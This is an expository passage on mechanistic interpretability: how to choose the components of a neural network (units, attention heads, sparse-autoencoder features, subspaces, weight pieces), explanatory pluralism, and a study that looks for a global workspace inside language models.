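Zednik replies that Simon's classes describe how systems are built, but the scope of mechanistic explanation also depends on what scientists can discover, and their methods keep improving. His counterexample is Beer's simulated creature, which Beer divided into an embodied brain and an environment, although the two interact constantly. Bechtel and Richardson could drop Simon's classes and say only that mechanistic explanation stops where decomposition and localisation fail. But researchers can also find mechanisms in other ways,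 for example by evolving simulated organisms, so Zednik doubts that anyone can set the limit in advance.

A system's class can depend on the variables used to describe it, which is another reason to doubt that Simon's classes set the limit. In the two-unit memory, near the state (0, 0), each unit's rate of change depends twice as much on its partner's activation as on its own. Divided into units, the pair is about as non-decomposable as a system can be. But near that state, the sum of the two activations and the difference between them don't affect each other. Further out, the tanh function makes them interact. A densely connected layer may likewise seem indivisible only because researchers describe it unit by unit.

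For some systems, no change of variables may help. *Network representation and complex systems* (Rathkopf, 2015) argues that network science is most valuable for these systems. In an epidemic, for example, whether three friends catch a disease depends almost immediately on whether the people they meet have it, so we cannot predict the infections in each group separately and then add them up. A graph records every contact, and a single number can then summarise the whole pattern of contacts.

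One such number is the *betweenness* of an edge, the share of shortest paths that use it. Suppose one road joins two groups of five towns, and direct roads connect all the towns within each group. The shortest paths between 25 of the 45 pairs of towns use the joining road, so its betweenness is about 0.56. A second road between two other towns in the two groups would halve the first road's betweenness without changing the road itself. In 2012, Pu Wang and colleagues predicted traffic in San Francisco and Boston better by combining a measure of this kind with the demand for travel on each road than by using demand alone.

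Rathkopf regards much of network science as a departure from the mechanistic approach, and he is right that betweenness doesn't belong to any part by itself. But the nodes in his examples, such as people and road junctions, are easy to tell apart. A researcher who wants to draw a graph of a trained network first has to choose what to treat as a node.

### Units and attention heads

The simplest choice is to use the parts that the designers built, which requires no extraction. Some units, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, make good components. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues found units that responded to recognisable visual concepts and affected a network's behaviour when the researchers manipulated them. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out that a unit can respond very selectively to something without the network depending on that unit.

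A common explanation for why units make poor components is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Two units are enough for three features if the features point 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature by measuring how far its state extends in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the first. Every feature changes the activation of unit 1, so no simple label fits that unit. The scheme works only if features rarely occur together, because when the first two are both fully active, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1.

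Attention heads are also ready-made components, and the circuit that chooses names in GPT-2 small is the best evidence that they can have distinct functions. However, the designers fixed the number and size of the heads before the model had learned any functions, so heads and functions may not match one to one. A head in GPT-2 small writes its output in 64 dimensions, which leaves room for several unrelated signals, and several heads may share one function.

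### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders were meant to recover the features that superposition hides. An autoencoder approximates a network's activations x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation, which can't be negative. There are usually many more features than units. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input.

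People often find these features easier to interpret than units, and changing a feature often changes the output in the way its label suggests. But the list of features depends on how many the researcher asks for. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic called this *feature splitting* in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which studied a layer of 512 units. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, which responded mainly to digits, to letters, and to strings that encode ordinary text.

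The penalty partly explains this. Suppose the activations for two related kinds of text have length 1 and point 40° apart. A single feature halfway between them approximates both, with a squared error of about 0.12. A larger autoencoder can remove the error by giving each kind of text its own feature, which needs a total activation of 1. It could also keep the shared feature and add others that mark the difference, but the total activation would then be 0.94 + 0.34 = 1.28. Training therefore favours separate features, even if the network uses the shared direction.

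A similar preference can make a feature misleading. David Chanin and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that a feature for words beginning with S can fail to activate on some words, such as "short", because the feature for that specific word already includes the information. Someone who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the network hadn't represented the first letter.

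Larger autoencoders can still find features that divide into smaller parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The list of features also depends on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only about 30% of their features.

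The other 70% could still be real features. If the network had about 437,000 real features and each run found 131,000 of them at random, two runs would also share about 30%. But the overlap would be equally low if many features were arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activity. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to intervene on the features that appear in only one run.

### Subspaces and pieces of the weights

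A subspace may be a more stable component than a single feature. A subspace is a set of directions taken together, such as a plane. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that features can differ between autoencoders even when the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. For example, if a network places numbers on a circle to add them, one analysis might describe the plane of that circle with horizontal and vertical axes, and another with axes turned by 30°. Both analyses describe the same plane, so the plane is a better component than either set of axes.

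Researchers can find subspaces by looking for the directions in which activity varies most, or by training a map, as in distributed alignment search. The first method may pick out activity that varies a lot but has little effect. The second can supply a connection that the network doesn't use, as it probably did with the carry signal in Llama 3.1. Reproducibility is also too easy to achieve if the subspace is large, since the whole activation space is perfectly reproducible but doesn't divide the network at all.

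Units, features and subspaces all describe activity. Another approach divides the weights, which determine how one layer's activity produces the next. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method for this in January 2025, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It was expensive and sensitive to its settings, so Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a more practical version in June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

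W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the input along one direction, v, and writes to the output along another, u. The pieces have to add up to W, so unlike an autoencoder's features, they leave nothing out. Training adjusts the pieces so that as few as possible are needed for each input. A piece is unnecessary for an input if shrinking the piece by a random amount hardly changes the network's output.

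The components depend on the inputs as well as the weights, because more than one set of components can add up to W. Suppose W returns any pair of numbers unchanged. It can be split exactly into one component for each axis or one for each diagonal. If every input lies on an axis, such as (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one component per input and the second needs two, so training favours the first. If every input lay on a diagonal, training would favour the second, even though the weights would be the same.

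Both methods recovered the expected parts of small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. This is a fair test, and harder than finding pieces that seem interpretable. In late 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the newer method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The extended method recovered the expected two-step circuit in a small model built to continue repeated patterns. In GPT-2 small, it found pieces associated with topics such as golf and basketball, but nobody has a correct list of that model's parts to compare them with.

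### One decomposition or many

Many researchers hope that one of these methods will eventually find the right parts. In a 2025 survey of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues object that this assumes networks have a single natural decomposition, regardless of what one wants to explain. On that assumption, feature splitting looks like a failure of the method, because the single base64 feature and the three narrower ones can't all be the true parts.

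Williams and colleagues defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often requires several models suited to different aims. They compare networks with living things, which biologists study at levels from ecosystems to molecules without asking which level is the real one. One decomposition of a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

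The best argument on the other side starts from the same standard. A network responds in one definite way to a given change, so if two decompositions lead to different predictions about that response, at least one of them is wrong. And a person who wants to be sure that a network contains no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users needs parts that account for everything the network does, not just whichever parts are convenient.

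Pluralism accounts well for the base64 features, since the three narrower ones can be parts of the broader one, much as cells are parts of an organ. It accounts less well for the 30% overlap between runs, because those autoencoders had the same size, data and purpose, so neither a difference of level nor a difference of aim explains why their features differ. A difference of perspective doesn't explain why the S feature doesn't activate on "short" either. A pluralist can accept all this, because allowing several good decompositions doesn't make every decomposition good. The two sides mostly disagree about whether one decomposition or several compatible ones would remain after researchers had rejected those that make false predictions. Nobody has come close to finding out for a large network.

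### From relevance to role to organisation

Describing a mechanism takes more than an agreed list of components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Zhimin Hu and colleagues separate three claims that researchers often conflate. A component is *causally relevant* if changing it changes the behaviour. Its *causal role* is the operation it performs. The *organisation* is how the roles depend on one another.

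Suppose one component doubles a number and another adds 3. Removing either changes the output, so both are relevant, and suitable tests could reveal what each does. But the pair might compute 2x + 3 or 2(x + 3), depending on which component acts first. If x is 4, removing the doubler leaves 7 in either order and removing the adder leaves 8, so these removals don't reveal the order. To find it from inside the network, a researcher could record the adder's input, which is 8 if the doubler comes first and 4 if it doesn't.

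Compensation is the main reason not to infer a component's role from its relevance to a behaviour. If experimenters suddenly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden loss disturbs downstream circuits that can work without the region once they have adjusted. An experimenter who only silenced the region would probably overestimate what it does.

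In language models, removing a component often understates its contribution. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that later parts of a model partly make up for a missing attention head, to a degree that varies between inputs. One cause is the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations before the model produces its output.

Suppose the final activations are (3, 4), the first number measures support for the right answer, and the model rescales the pair to length 1. The support is then 0.6. If one head contributed (2, 2), it supplied two-thirds of the support before rescaling. Removing it leaves (1, 2), which rescales to about (0.45, 0.89), so the final support falls by only about a quarter. The rescaling alone makes the drop this small, although it can look as if other components changed to compensate for the missing head.

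Recording the activations before and after rescaling would reveal the cause. Hu and colleagues recommend returning to the choice of components after describing the organisation, since the organisation may be more stable than the parts. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that some circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different heads carried them out.

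Rabiza describes an optional final step, *recomposition*, in which researchers put the parts back together in a working model. Doing so tests the organisation more directly than listing the parts' roles can. The hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors is an example.

### A workspace inside a language model

Researchers sometimes borrow an organisation from another science and look for it in a network. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with global workspace theory in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work mostly on their own, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from.

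To look for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations h would change the final activations at that point in the text and later ones, then average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations in a token's direction makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that token at some point. The *J-space* consists of the activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations.

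They then swapped concepts in the model's activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the activations extend 5 units along the "spider" direction and 1 along "ant", a swap changes these to 1 and 5 and changes nothing else. After this swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Such swaps produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

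This establishes causal relevance, and it suggests a role, which is to hold an intermediate result. Three further experiments bear on organisation.

The first concerns the route by which a concept affects the answer. The researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, although that part carried only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder redirected it on 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. Most of the remainder's effect evidently passed through the J-space.

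The second tested whether many processes read the same direction. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked well for countries and badly for numbers. The researchers leave open whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

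The third tested which processes don't depend on the J-space. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, changing the character count in the J-space changed the model's answer when it was asked for a line's length, but not where it broke the line. The model evidently has at least two routes from the same information to its output, which a list of features would not have shown.

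### What the word "workspace" adds

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited and published. In it, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research distinguish three possible claims. The weakest is that certain representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace as the theory describes it, with separate modules that all receive its contents.

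Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. The lens selects directions by their influence on the model's output, so their wide effects aren't too surprising, and each direction might produce those effects by a different mechanism. On the strongest claim, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. Information also passes through a transformer's layers only once per token, whereas the brain's workspace is thought to depend on loops.

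Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space", but takes no strong view on whether this is a global workspace. A model that reasons in several steps has to store the results of the early steps somewhere, and a common format lets many later processes use them. Much of what the swaps showed can be predicted from this reasoning, without any theory of consciousness.

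The borrowed theory has still been useful because it suggested experiments. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, proposed adapting tests that psychologists use on people. In one resulting experiment, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to either name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the "France" direction from the early layers of the J-space had almost no effect on the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail to avoid the word about five times as often. The early and late layers therefore use the same concept differently, and this finding about organisation does not depend on what the J-space is called.

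The theory also predicts that concepts compete for a limited space and that each enters it all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache consider this only partly established. Later analyses showed an ambiguous input settling into one interpretation in the later layers, and keeping a concept active made the model moderately worse at arithmetic. The estimate of 25 active concepts is less informative, because several tokens can stand for one idea, and the lens misses ideas that no single token expresses.

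Butlin and colleagues point out that nobody yet has a mechanistic account of how information enters the J-space. The swaps show much about what happens to a concept once it is there, but not which attention heads or other parts put "spider" there, or what kept other concepts out. "Workspace" therefore names a mechanism sketch, in which the processes that control entry are still unspecified.
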